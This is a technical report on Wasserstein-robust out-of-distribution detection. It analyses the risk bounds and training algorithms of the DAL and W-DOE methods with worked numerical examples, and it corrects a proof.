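Gao and colleagues tested how quickly the method detects a change in a person's activity, using data from smartphones that people carried while walking, jogging, climbing stairs, sitting or standing. The phones recorded acceleration in three directions 20 times a second. The researchers compared the method with Hotelling's control chart, which raises an alarm when a reading is too far from the training mean, relative to the usual variation. Over 100 sequences, the robust detectors responded to the change sooner on average at the same false-alarm rate, and the hinge version was faster than the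 exponential one.

Hotelling's chart uses only the mean and covariance of the readings, and the experiment included no detector that was equally flexible but not robust. The improvement may therefore come more from the flexibility than from the Wasserstein balls. To set the radius, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew both samples from the pre-change readings and made the balls large enough that the two samples usually looked alike. That radius covers sampling error but not activities that differ from those in the samples.

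## The risk bound for a detector trained on the worst case

If the mismatch is at most $\rho$, the robust risk $R_\rho$ is an upper bound on $R_O$. A guarantee for a trained detector must also account for finite training samples and for deployment outliers outside the ball. Wang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their method, DAL (Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning), in *Learning to Augment Distributions*.

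### What the theorems assume and state

DAL looks for the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the training version of $R_I + \alpha R_\rho$, in which the ball has its centre at the sample of auxiliary outliers. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The $n$ in-distribution examples and the $m$ auxiliary outliers are independent draws from their distributions.
- Both losses lie between 0 and some maximum $A$. (The paper allows a separate maximum for each.)
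- The distance between inputs is a continuous metric.
- Training finds the exact minimum.
- For Theorem 3 only, the outlier loss has Lipschitz constant $L$.

Theorem 2 covers the robust objective itself. For any radius $\rho > 0$, with probability at least $1-4e^{-t}$,

$$R_I(\hat w) + \alpha R_\rho(\hat w) \le \min_w\bigl[R_I(w) + \alpha R_\rho(w)\bigr] + \epsilon_\rho.$$

Theorem 3 replaces the robust risk on the left with the risk on deployment outliers:

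$$R_I(\hat w) + \alpha R_O(\hat w) \le \min_w\bigl[R_I(w) + \alpha R_\rho(w)\bigr] + \alpha L\max\{W(D_O,D_A)-\rho,\,0\} + \epsilon_\rho.$$

The middle term on the right is the residual, the part of the mismatch that the ball does not cover. The last term is the sampling error,

$$\epsilon_\rho = \frac{b_0 A H_I}{\sqrt n} + 2A\sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}} + \frac{\alpha b_1 A^{3/2} H_O}{\rho\sqrt m} + \alpha b_2 A\sqrt{\frac{2t}{m}},$$

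where $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed numbers that the paper does not give. $H_I$ and $H_O$ measure how varied the networks' losses are. They come from covering numbers, which count how many loss functions it takes to have one within a chosen tolerance of every network's loss on every input.

The proof of Theorem 2 follows the same steps as the proof for ordinary outlier exposure. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, $t$ must be about 4.4. With 50,000 in-distribution images and a maximum loss of 10.13, the second part of $\epsilon_\rho$ alone is then 0.27 (author's calculation).

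### A mixture on the edge of the ball

The residual comes from a short argument. Write $W_{OA}$ for the mismatch $W(D_O, D_A)$ and suppose that it exceeds $\rho$, so that $D_O$ is outside the ball. Mix the two kinds of outlier in the proportions

$$D' = \theta D_O + (1-\theta)D_A, \qquad \theta = \frac{\rho}{W_{OA}}.$$

To turn $D_A$ into $D'$, leave a share $1-\theta$ of the mass where it is and move the rest by the cheapest plan for reaching $D_O$. This costs $\theta W_{OA} = \rho$, so $D'$ is on the edge of the ball. Turning $D'$ into $D_O$ means moving the share $1-\theta$ that stayed behind, at a cost of $W_{OA} - \rho$. The Lipschitz bound for this second move gives

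$$R_O \le \mathbb{E}_{D'}\,\ell(x) + L(W_{OA}-\rho) \le R_\rho + L(W_{OA}-\rho).$$

The second inequality holds because $D'$ is in the ball and $R_\rho$ is the highest expected loss there. If $D_O$ is also in the ball, $R_O$ is at most $R_\rho$ and there is no residual. Combining this with Theorem 2 gives Theorem 3.

In the three-point example, the mismatch is 1.1. At a radius of 0.55, $D'$ is an equal mixture of the two kinds of outlier, with an expected loss of 0.495. The robust risk is 0.513 and the residual is $0.3 \times 0.55 = 0.165$, so the bound on $R_O$ is 0.68, compared with a true value of 0.64.

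Wang and colleagues motivate DAL with a lemma, based on the same mixture, showing that some distribution in the ball is at most $W_{OA}-\rho$ from $D_O$. DAL instead trains on the worst distribution in the ball, which may resemble $D_O$ very little. The guarantee holds only because the loss on the worst distribution is at least as high as the loss on the mixture.

The mixture also gives a bound that needs no Lipschitz constant. Its expected loss is exactly $\theta R_O + (1-\theta)R_A$, and this cannot exceed $R_\rho$. Rearranging gives

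$$R_O \le R_A + \frac{W_{OA}}{\rho}\,(R_\rho - R_A)$$

whenever $\rho$ is at most $W_{OA}$ (author's own derivation). This is never worse than the version with the residual, because $R_\rho - R_A$ is at most $L\rho$. For a network whose loss is very steep in a few places, it can be far better. If $R_A = 0$, $R_\rho = 0.1$ at a radius of 1, the mismatch is 3 and $L = 10$, it gives 0.3, while the version with the residual gives 20.1.

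### The sampling term at small radii

The third part of $\epsilon_\rho$ is proportional to $1/\rho$, so it grows without limit as the radius $\rho$ shrinks to zero. This happens even though DAL then becomes ordinary outlier exposure, which has a finite sampling error.

This part comes from the dual formula, which averages only over auxiliary outliers, so the robust risk can be estimated from a sample of $D_A$ without samples from the other distributions in the ball. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) bounds the error of this estimate by an expression that contains the factor $\gamma$. The best $\gamma$ cannot be much larger than $2A/\rho$, because the term $\gamma\rho$ alone would then exceed any possible loss. Substituting a limit of this kind for $\gamma$ produces the $1/\rho$.

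Wang and colleagues give conditions, in their Corollary 1, under which the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt m$ without growing at small radii. The corollary assumes that both losses are Lipschitz in the weights as well as that the outlier loss is Lipschitz in the input, and that the weights lie in a bounded region. The third part of the sampling error then becomes

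$$\alpha b_1\min\left\{L,\frac{A}{\rho}\right\}\sqrt{\frac{V L_w k}{m}},$$

where $k$ is the number of weights, $V$ is the largest distance between two settings of the weights, and $L_w$ is the Lipschitz constant of the outlier loss with respect to the weights. The growth stops at a radius of $A/L$. With $A = 10.13$ and $L = 0.38$, the values from earlier examples, this cap applies at every radius below about 27. Letting the radius go to zero now gives back the bound for ordinary outlier exposure. The square root is still a problem, because with two million weights and 50,000 outliers $\sqrt{k/m}$ is 6.3 before any of the other factors (author's own arithmetic).

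Neither form can be quite right, because both depend on the unit of distance. Switching pixel values from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-255 scale leaves every loss unchanged but makes this part of the sampling error 255 times smaller. The factor $\gamma$ is also unnecessary. For a fixed $\gamma$, replacing one network with another changes the largest penalised loss by no more than the largest change in the loss itself, so a set of functions that covers the losses covers the penalised losses equally well (author's own check). Sinha and colleagues give a version of the theorem for losses that are Lipschitz in the weights, and it does not contain $\gamma$.

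Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, prove a bound without this defect. For a Wasserstein-1 ball and inputs no more than a distance $d_{\max}$ apart, the robust risk of the trained model exceeds the lowest possible robust risk by at most

$$\frac{48H}{\sqrt m} + \frac{48L\,d_{\max}}{\sqrt m} + 3A\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $H$ is again a measure of variety based on covering numbers. The radius does not appear. The second term pays for the search over $\gamma$, which never has to go above $L$, and it contains distance only through the product $L\,d_{\max}$. An earlier bound by the same two researchers did grow without limit as the radius shrank, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018), which also points out that the later one does not reduce to the usual bound at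 radius zero.

This bound is still far too large for images. With $L = 0.38$, $d_{\max} = 55.4$ and 50,000 auxiliary outliers, the second term is 4.5. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 million outliers (author's own arithmetic). Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and suggest evaluating the dual formula on test examples instead.

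That suggestion suits a detector that has already been trained. If the developer keeps $m'$ auxiliary outliers out of training and fixes $\gamma$ beforehand, the bound has to hold for only one network, so it does not involve covering numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the robust risk is then at most the value of the dual formula on the held-out outliers plus $A\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m')}$. With $m' = 10{,}000$, $A = 10.13$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 0.12 (author's own derivation). However, the calculation requires the exact maximum for every outlier, and Sinha and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind.

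### Where the cost of the mismatch goes

For every network, $R_\rho$ is at most $R_A + L\rho$, so the lowest robust objective is at most $\alpha L\rho$ above the lowest ordinary one. Adding the residual gives, for any radius up to $W_{OA}$,

$$\min_w\bigl[R_I + \alpha R_\rho\bigr] + \alpha L(W_{OA}-\rho) \le \min_w\bigl[R_I+\alpha R_A\bigr] + \alpha L\,W_{OA}.$$

The right-hand side is the bound for ordinary outlier exposure. Ignoring sampling terms, the robust bound is therefore never worse at these radii, and it is better only if the lowest robust objective rises by less than $\alpha L$ per unit of radius. A larger radius reduces the residual mismatch term but can raise the lowest robust objective, and the bound improves by the difference between these two changes (author's own derivation).

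The three-point example shows how small the saving can be when the detector is fixed. Its true $R_O$ is 0.64 (author's own calculation).

| Radius $\rho$ | Robust risk | Residual | Bound on $R_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.680 |
| 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| 1.1 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 |
| 1.6 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 2.1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Up to a radius of 0.5, the adversary moves outliers along the steepest stretch of the loss. The robust risk rises by 0.3 per unit of radius, which cancels the fall in the residual and keeps the bound at 0.68. After that, the robust risk rises by only 0.25 per unit, so the bound falls by 0.05 per unit. Beyond the mismatch of 1.1, the residual is zero and a larger radius only makes the bound worse. The best radius for the bound is always equal to the mismatch, which the developer doesn't know.

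Wang and colleagues note that a larger radius shrinks the residual but may raise the minimum of the robust objective. They treat the radius as a setting to tune.

Robust training looks less favourable when the trained detector is compared with the best possible one for the deployment outliers. Lee and Raginsky show that the robust risk is at most $2L\rho$ above the risk on any distribution in the ball. If the radius equals the mismatch, the robustly trained detector therefore comes within $2\alpha L\,W_{OA}$ of the lowest achievable $R_I + \alpha R_O$, plus sampling error. Ordinary outlier exposure has the same guarantee, because replacing $R_O$ by $R_A$ adds at most $\alpha L\,W_{OA}$ and changing back adds at most the same amount again (author's own derivation). Any advantage of robust training must therefore come from features of the problem that $L$ and $W_{OA}$ do not capture.

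### In-distribution data inside the ball

One such feature is the position of the in-distribution data, because a Wasserstein-1 adversary can pass off in-distribution images as outliers. The mixing argument shows how many. Write $D_I$ for the distribution of in-distribution inputs and $W_{IA}$ for its Wasserstein distance from $D_A$. The ball contains the distribution

$$(1-s)D_A + sD_I, \qquad s = \frac{\rho}{W_{IA}},$$

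in which a share $s$ of the supposed outliers are genuine in-distribution data. The robust risk is therefore at least $(1-s)R_A + s\,\mathbb{E}_{D_I}\ell(x)$. The derivations and numbers on this conflict are the author's own.

In the Gaussian example with an auxiliary mean of 3.5, $W_{IA}$ is 6 and the radius must be 3 to cover the deployment outliers, so $s$ is one half. At the same distances, the ten-class classifier with a confidence of 0.99 and an outlier loss of at least 3.82 on in-distribution images has a robust risk of at least 1.91, even if it predicts the uniform distribution on every real outlier. This is above 1.76, so the bound guarantees nothing at a threshold of 0.9. More data or a smoother network with the same confidence would not help.

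We can calculate how far robust training lowers confidence on in-distribution data in an example where all the auxiliary outliers lie at one point, 6 units from every in-distribution image and 3 from every deployment outlier. Each in-distribution image clearly belongs to one of ten classes, $\alpha = 1$, and any network is allowed if its outlier loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The adversary's best strategy is to move a share $s$ of the outliers onto in-distribution images. The optimal prediction on those images follows from the formula for ordinary outlier exposure, with each image also counting as an outlier with weight $\alpha s$, so the correct class gets a probability of $(1+s/10)/(1+s)$.

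| Radius $\rho$ | In-distribution share $s$ | Confidence on in-distribution data | Lowest robust objective | Residual | Bound on $R_I + R_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.999 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.87 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

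Here robust training lowers the bound from 3.00 to 0.75, because the lowest robust objective rises by much less than 1 per unit of radius. Choosing a radius of 2 instead of 3 would raise the bound by 0.85, while choosing 4 would raise it by 0.12. In the three-point example, choosing too large a radius raises the bound more than choosing too small a one, so there is no general rule about which error is safer.

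Even the best bound in the table guarantees little about missed outliers. At a radius of 3, the network gives in-distribution images a confidence of 0.70, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.70. The robust risk is 0.40, and an outlier that gets past this threshold has a loss of at least 0.79, so the bound guarantees only that the detector misses at most about half of the deployment outliers.

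No other loss or network can do much better. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution data also accepts 95% of the in-distribution images that the adversary passes off as outliers. Its worst-case missed-outlier rate is therefore at least $0.95s$. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, the radius must satisfy

$$\rho \le \frac{0.05}{0.95}\,W_{IA} \approx 0.053\,W_{IA}.$$

With $D_I$ 6 units away, that radius is 0.32, about a tenth of the radius needed to cover the deployment outliers. At a radius of 3, no detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can be guaranteed to miss fewer than 47.5% of outliers.

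The detector may perform much better than its bound guarantees. The network in the table can predict the uniform distribution on all deployment outliers. If it does, its confidence of 0.70 on in-distribution data separates the two perfectly. More generally, replacing a share $s$ of the auxiliary outliers with in-distribution data changes the density ratio $r = p_I/p_A$ to $r/(1-s+sr)$. The new ratio still increases with $r$, so a network that learned it exactly would rank inputs as before.

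Such contamination does harm detection in real networks. In *W-DOE*, Wang and colleagues mixed in-distribution data into the auxiliary outliers. As the share of in-distribution data rose from 10% to 50%, FPR95 rose from 40.5% to 56.5% for ordinary outlier exposure and from 30.8% to 60.9% for their robust method. The paper labels these results CIFAR-10, but they are probably for CIFAR-100, because its other results give outlier exposure an FPR95 of about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100. The contaminated results labelled CIFAR-100 are much lower, rising from 9.1% to 14.7% for outlier exposure and from 6.0% to 14.0% for the robust method. The robust method did better in both sets at a share of 10%, but at 50% it was worse in the first set and only 0.7 points better in the second. The contamination in this experiment is a fixed part of the data, whereas a Wasserstein adversary adds in-distribution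 inputs only when that raises the loss.

### Regret instead of risk

*W-DOE* replaces the robust risk with the worst-case regret, which subtracts the lowest achievable loss on each distribution:

$$G_\rho(w) = \sup_{D':\,W(D',D_A)\le\rho}\Bigl[R(w;D') - \inf_v R(v;D')\Bigr],$$

where $R(w;D')$ is the expected outlier loss of the network with weights $w$ on $D'$. Wang and colleagues give limited fitting power as their reason. Some outliers have a high loss that the model cannot reduce, so training on them is wasted effort, while a high regret identifies outliers on which the model can still improve.

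Their Theorem 5 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_I(\hat w)+\alpha R_O(\hat w) \le \min_w\bigl[R_I(w)+\alpha G_\rho(w)\bigr] + \alpha L\max\{W_{OA}-\rho,0\} + \frac{(2+4\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\min\{m,n\}}} + \inf_w R_O(w),$$

with the same $\epsilon$ as in their bound for ordinary outlier exposure. The last term is the lowest possible loss on the deployment outliers.

This reason is weak for the KL outlier loss, because regret equals risk whenever the family includes a network that always predicts the uniform distribution. A good classifier cannot predict the uniform distribution on outliers that look like in-distribution images while staying confident on the real ones. The infimum in $G_\rho$ does not reflect this conflict because it leaves out $R_I$.

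A regret that included $R_I$ would take the conflict into account. It would be the difference between a network's total, $R_I$ plus its loss on $D'$, and the lowest total that any network could reach for the same $D'$. In the example with ten classes, at a radius of 3 and with no limit on how steep the networks can be, minimising the worst case of this regret gives a confidence of 0.87 on in-distribution data instead of 0.70, and the regret is at most 0.14. The deployment outliers are separable from the in-distribution data, so the lowest total for them is zero and $R_I + R_O$ is at most 0.14, compared with 0.75 under robust risk (author's own derivation). A developer who did not know that the outliers were separable could claim only that the detector's total was within 0.14 of the lowest possible.

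*Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) studies decisions with uncertain linear costs. It defines regret for each outcome as the cost of the decision minus the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the outcome beforehand. Over a Wasserstein-1 ball, the worst-case expected regret is the ordinary expected regret plus a penalty that draws the decision towards the centre of the permitted region. The expected value of this regret is linear in the distribution, as risk is. The regret in *W-DOE* subtracts a separate minimum for each distribution, so it is not linear, which causes a problem in the proof.

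### Checking the proof of the regret bound

The proof first compares the expected regret on each distribution in the ball with an empirical regret on the same distribution. An empirical risk is an average over a sample, but the developer has samples only from $D_A$. The proof's Rademacher bound covers all networks for one sampled distribution, but not infinitely many distributions without samples.

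The proof also bounds $R_I(\hat w)$ and $G_\rho(\hat w)$ separately, as though $\hat w$ minimised each, when it minimises only their weighted sum. For example, in the table above, the best network at a radius of 3 has an in-distribution loss of 0.36, although other networks have almost none.

Both steps can be repaired (author's own argument). Regret is the largest expected difference $\ell_w(x) - \ell_v(x)$ over all competing networks $v$. For each competitor, the worst case of this expected difference over the ball has the form of a robust risk, which the dual formula turns into an average over auxiliary outliers. Bounding the sampling error of the whole objective at once then handles the weighted sum, though with different constants.

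The residual needs a larger correction because Wang and colleagues derive it by applying to regret a lemma that they prove only for risk. Regret involves the difference between two losses, which can change by as much as $2L$ per unit of distance, so in general the residual should be $2\alpha L\max\{W_{OA}-\rho,0\}$.

An example constructed for this report shows that the factor of two is necessary. Inputs lie at one of two points, 1 unit apart. All auxiliary outliers are at the first point, and all deployment outliers are at the second. There are only two networks to choose from, and $\alpha = 1$.

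| Network | In-distribution loss | Loss at the first point | Loss at the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the outliers to the second point. Network 1 then has a risk of 1.1 and network 2 a risk of 0.9, so network 1 has a worst-case regret of 0.2 and network 2 has none. The objective is 0.2 for network 1 and 0.3 for network 2, so training selects network 1. With unlimited data, Theorem 5 would bound $R_I + R_O$ by $0.2 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.1$, but the true value is 2. Replacing the residual of 0.9 with 1.8 raises the bound to exactly 2. If the family includes a network with zero outlier loss everywhere, regret equals risk and the original residual is correct.

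Wang and colleagues conclude from Theorem 5 that their bound is "much tighter" than the one for ordinary outlier exposure, because the residual shrinks as the radius grows. That comparison leaves out the lowest robust objective, which grows with the radius. Later in the paper, they use this growth to argue that W-DOE has a tighter bound than their previous method, which had no limit on the radius. The growth matters just as much in the comparison with outlier exposure.

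How much tighter the bound is depends on the problem. When regret equals risk, it falls by three quarters in the ten-class example but by less than 5% in the three-point example. The sampling term, however, increases. At $\alpha = 1$, its coefficient is 6 in Theorem 5, compared with 4 in the bound for outlier exposure. With 50,000 samples of each kind, a maximum loss of 10.13 and a probability of 95%, the part of this term that does not depend on the network's complexity rises from 0.22 to 0.33. That increase is larger than the saving of 0.03 in the three-point example (author's own arithmetic).

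They attribute the growth of the robust objective mainly to the model's limited fitting power. But in the ten-class example, the objective grows even though the networks can be steep enough to separate every real outlier from the in-distribution data. It grows because the ball contains distributions that overlap with $D_I$, and no network can be both confident and unconfident on the same image, whatever its capacity.

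### A conditional promise

Without the residual, Theorem 3 is again conditional and bounds $R_I + \alpha R_O$ only if $D_O$ is within $\rho$ of $D_A$. The probability in the theorem covers only the random draw of the training samples. A probability of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that $D_O$ is within $\rho$ of $D_A$, or that the detector will flag the next outlier.

The bound holds for every distribution in the ball on the same sampling event. It therefore still applies if the outliers change after release, or if someone who has studied the detector chooses them, provided that their distribution stays in the ball. If it leaves the ball, the bound rises by $\alpha L$ for each unit of extra distance, so it loosens gradually when $L$ is small but can quickly become useless when $L$ is large.

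When unlabelled examples from the new distribution are available, Lee and Raginsky propose setting the radius $\rho$ to the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and those examples, plus an allowance for the sampling error in each. For Wasserstein-1, the allowance shrinks as the sample size to the power $-1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. With $d = 3{,}072$, as in a small colour photograph, the allowance for 50,000 images is still 99.6% of the allowance for a single image (author's own arithmetic), although they describe the convergence as rapid. Without unlabelled examples from the new distribution, the developer has to justify the choice of $\rho$ from knowledge of where the detector will be used.

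## The training algorithms and where they depart from the theory

The guarantees for robust training apply to weights that exactly minimise the worst-case loss over a fixed ball of distributions. Nobody knows how to find these weights for a deep network. DAL and W-DOE replace the exact worst case with a few gradient steps on each batch, and W-DOE also drops the ball's radius.

### One training step of DAL

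Wang and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its embedding), and a final layer, which turns the embedding into raw outputs for the classes. DAL's adversary changes the embedding rather than the image, because searching over images would take longer and could easily get stuck at a poor solution.

1. Draw 128 in-distribution images and 256 auxiliary outliers, and compute each outlier's embedding $e(x)$.
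2. Give each outlier a perturbation $p$ that starts as random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each coordinate.
3. Take ten gradient-ascent steps of size 1 on $\ell(e(x)+p) - \gamma\lVert p\rVert_1$, where $\lVert p\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.
4. Replace $\gamma$ with $\gamma - \beta\,(\rho - \text{average }\lVert p\rVert_1)$, and keep the result between 0 and 10.
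5. Take one gradient-descent step on the network's weights, using the in-distribution loss plus the outlier loss at the perturbed embeddings.

The fourth step is gradient descent on the dual formula, whose slope in $\gamma$ is the radius $\rho$ minus the average distance the outliers moved. With $\rho$ set to 10 and the rate $\beta$ to 0.01, $\gamma$ rises by 0.2 if the outliers moved by 30 on average, which increases the penalty on movement in the next batch. If they did not move at all, $\gamma$ falls by 0.1, so it can go from 10 to 0 in 100 training steps, or about a quarter of a pass through the data (author's own arithmetic). The formula Wang and colleagues print for the limits on $\gamma$ would always return zero, but their description makes the intended range clear.

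The noise in the second step is necessary. When the network predicts the uniform distribution for an outlier, the outlier loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a search starting there would never move. In an example constructed for this report, a network has two classes, a single number $z$ as its embedding, and raw outputs $z$ and $-z$. Its outlier loss is $\log\cosh z$, which is zero at $z=0$. Without a penalty, a search that starts from a perturbation of 0.001 roughly doubles it with each early step. It reaches 0.50 after nine steps and 0.97 after ten, where the loss is 0.41. How far the search gets therefore depends on the noise and the number of steps as well as on the radius.

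When $\gamma$ is high, the step size can keep the search from settling at a maximum. At $\gamma = 10$, the penalty changes each coordinate of the perturbation by 10 in a single step. A coordinate near zero jumps to about 10 or −10 and returns on the next step, so the search alternates between distant points (author's own calculation).

### Changing the weights instead of the outliers

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) introduced DOE (distribution-agnostic outlier exposure), the predecessor of W-DOE. Its adversary changes the network's weights. A weight of 2 applied to an input of 3 gives 6. Raising the weight by 10% gives 6.6, which is also what the original weight gives for an input of 3.3. For a layer with weight matrix $U$ and input $z$,

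$$\bigl[U(I+\lambda A)\bigr]z = U\bigl[(I+\lambda A)z\bigr],$$

so the changed layer treats $z$ exactly as the original layer would treat the transformed input $(I+\lambda A)z$. Training with changed weights can therefore expose the network to new outliers without anyone generating them.

Some weight changes have effects that no change to the input can reproduce. Suppose one input feeds two outputs, each through a weight of 1, so the outputs are always equal. Raising only the first weight to 1.1 turns an input of 3 into outputs of 3.3 and 3, which the original layer cannot produce from any input (author's own example). The first layer of an image network usually has more outputs than inputs, so no image can reproduce the effects of many possible weight changes there.

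Wang and colleagues argue that changes of the form in the equation above give the inputs of a whole ReLU network a new distribution, although their proof relies on an approximation for the ReLU units. They measure the difference by a KL divergence, which they give as the logarithm of the determinant of $I+\lambda A$. That formula leaves out a term. For a standard normal input scaled by 1.1, it gives 0.095, but the true divergence is 0.0085 (author's own check). A positive KL divergence also doesn't show how far the new distribution is from $D_A$ in Wasserstein distance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

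DOE searches for the weight perturbation with the highest regret and limits only the perturbation's size. In tests on CIFAR-100, however, adding a constant, Gaussian noise or uniform noise to the weights also gave better detection than ordinary outlier exposure. At least part of DOE's benefit may therefore come from training with perturbed weights, whether or not the perturbation is the one with the highest regret.

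### One training step of W-DOE

W-DOE adds a penalty based on how far the weight change moves the outliers. The exact transformed images are hard to compute, so the penalty uses how far the outliers' embeddings move instead. W-DOE uses one weight change $p$ for all the outliers, because a separate search for each would multiply the computation by at least the number of outliers. After ten initial steps of ordinary outlier exposure, each training step on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 goes as follows.

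1. Draw 128 in-distribution images and 256 auxiliary outliers.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to $p$, of a stand-in for regret minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance between each outlier's embeddings with and without the weight change. The factor $\gamma$ is always 4.
3. Replace $p$ with $0.4p$ plus 0.6 times this gradient.
4. Pick $\lambda$ at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and take one gradient-descent step on $R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w+\lambda p)$, estimated from the batch.

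The stand-in is necessary because exact regret requires the lowest possible loss on every distribution in the ball. Wang and colleagues multiply the network's raw outputs $z_k$ by a number $t$ and take the slope of the outlier loss at $t=1$. Their reasoning is that a steep slope means the network is far from its best. The square of the slope is

$$\kappa(x) = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(x)\,z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\right)^2.$$

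A low average $\kappa$ guarantees a low average loss, a useful property of this stand-in that they do not mention. At $t=0$ all raw outputs are zero, so the prediction is uniform and the loss is zero. The loss is convex in $t$, so between $t=0$ and $t=1$ it cannot rise by more than its slope at $t=1$, and hence $\ell(x)\le\sqrt{\kappa(x)}$. But $\kappa$ penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the loss does. When the largest probability in a ten-class prediction rises from 0.55 to 0.91, with the rest shared equally, the outlier loss rises from 0.45 to 1.85 while $\kappa$ rises from 1.2 to 13.4 (author's own derivation).

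The latest three gradients make up 94% of $p$, the moving average in the third step. If the gradient stayed the same from batch to batch, $p$ would settle at that gradient, and $w+\lambda p$ would be one gradient-ascent step from $w$ (author's own calculation). This closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep a low loss when its weights move a little in the worst direction. Wang and colleagues cite that method when they explain why noise in the weights can make a network more robust.

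### What the approximations do to the guarantee

The table compares the setting of the theorems with the two algorithms.

| | Theorems | DAL | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fixed metric on the inputs | Sum of absolute differences between embeddings | Squared Euclidean distance between embeddings |
| What the adversary changes | The distribution of outliers | The embedding of each outlier | One set of weights for all outliers |
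| Search | Exact maximum | Ten gradient steps | One gradient step per batch, averaged with earlier ones |
| Limit on movement | Fixed radius | Radius of 10, with $\gamma$ at most 10 | Fixed $\gamma$, no radius |

#### A distance that changes during training

The embedding depends on the network's weights, so each update changes the distance and which distributions lie inside the ball. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for DAL, their theorem applies only to the embedding space. Even there, the theorem assumes that the distance is the same for all networks.

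For DAL, it is possible to calculate what an exact search would find (author's own derivation). Let $w_{kj}$ be the final-layer weight from coordinate $j$ of the embedding to class $k$, and let $\bar w_j$ be its average over the classes. Define

$$S = \max_{k,j}\,|w_{kj}-\bar w_j|.$$

Changing the embedding by a total of one unit, summed over its coordinates, changes the outlier loss by at most $S$. Far out along the steepest coordinate, the loss does rise by almost $S$ per unit. DAL does not restrict where a perturbed embedding can go, so an exact adversary would move a tiny share of the outliers a huge distance in that direction. The robust risk is therefore exactly

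$$R_\rho = R_A + S\rho.$$

The Lipschitz bound is exact here, and the worst case is just a penalty on the largest final-layer weight, so computing it requires no search.

Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the final-layer weights by 10 leaves all predictions the same but cuts the penalty $S\rho$ to a tenth. Training can therefore lower the robust risk without improving detection, unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, limits the scale of the embeddings.

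The earlier ten-class example, with its threshold of 0.9, shows how much the scale of the embeddings matters. To guarantee that the detector misses at most 5% of outliers, the robust risk must be at most 0.088, so with a radius of 10, $S$ can be at most 0.0088. Ignoring the final layer's constant terms, the network can then reach a confidence of 0.9 on an in-distribution image only if the absolute values in the image's embedding add up to at least 450. A radius of 10 allows a change of about 2% in an embedding that large.

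#### A search that stops short

Computing an upper bound from the dual formula requires the maximum penalised loss for each outlier. Gradient ascent finds the loss at only one point, which may be below that maximum. A low loss at the end of the search therefore does not prove that the network is robust, because the search may have missed a point with a higher loss.

In the two-class network, let all the auxiliary outliers have embedding 0 and let the radius be 0.5. Here $S=1$, so the robust risk is 0.50. At $\gamma=0.6$, a search that starts near zero and takes small steps returns to zero, because the loss is almost flat there and the penalty is not. The penalised loss at zero is zero, so adding $\gamma\rho$ gives a supposed upper limit of 0.30, which is below the robust risk. Farther out, the loss rises by nearly 1 per unit and outweighs the penalty, so the true maximum at this $\gamma$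 is infinite (author's own example).

W-DOE restricts the adversary further by making it use the same weight change for every outlier. A Wasserstein-1 adversary can turn a few outliers into copies of in-distribution images and leave the rest unchanged, which a shared weight change will rarely do. Training against this weaker adversary may well produce a better detector, since it is less likely to penalize high confidence on in-distribution data, but the resulting loss gives little information about the worst distribution in the ball.

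#### A penalty without a radius

The theorem for W-DOE contains a radius, but the algorithm does not supply a value for it. As with any fixed penalty, the distance that outliers move depends on the current network, and here also on the random choice of $\lambda$. For small weight changes, the squared distance grows with $\lambda^2$, so it is about a million times larger at $\lambda=0.1$ than at $\lambda=0.0001$ (this report's calculation). A developer could record the average movement in each batch, but that would describe only the points the search visited.

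The squared distance weakens the guarantee even if the search is exact. Suppose every deployment outlier lies 3 units from its auxiliary counterpart. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 1 contains a mixture in which a third of the outliers come from $D_O$, which leaves a residual of $2L$. If the average squared distance must be at most 1, only a ninth of the outliers can come from $D_O$, because each of them has a squared distance of 9. The residual is then $\frac{8}{9}\times 3L \approx 2.7L$ (author's own derivation).

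#### A radius chosen without the deployment outliers

Wang and colleagues tune both algorithms on validation data held out from the in-distribution data and the auxiliary outliers. This is common practice and keeps the test collections out of training. But the held-out outliers come from $D_A$, so they can't be used to estimate how far $D_O$ is from $D_A$.

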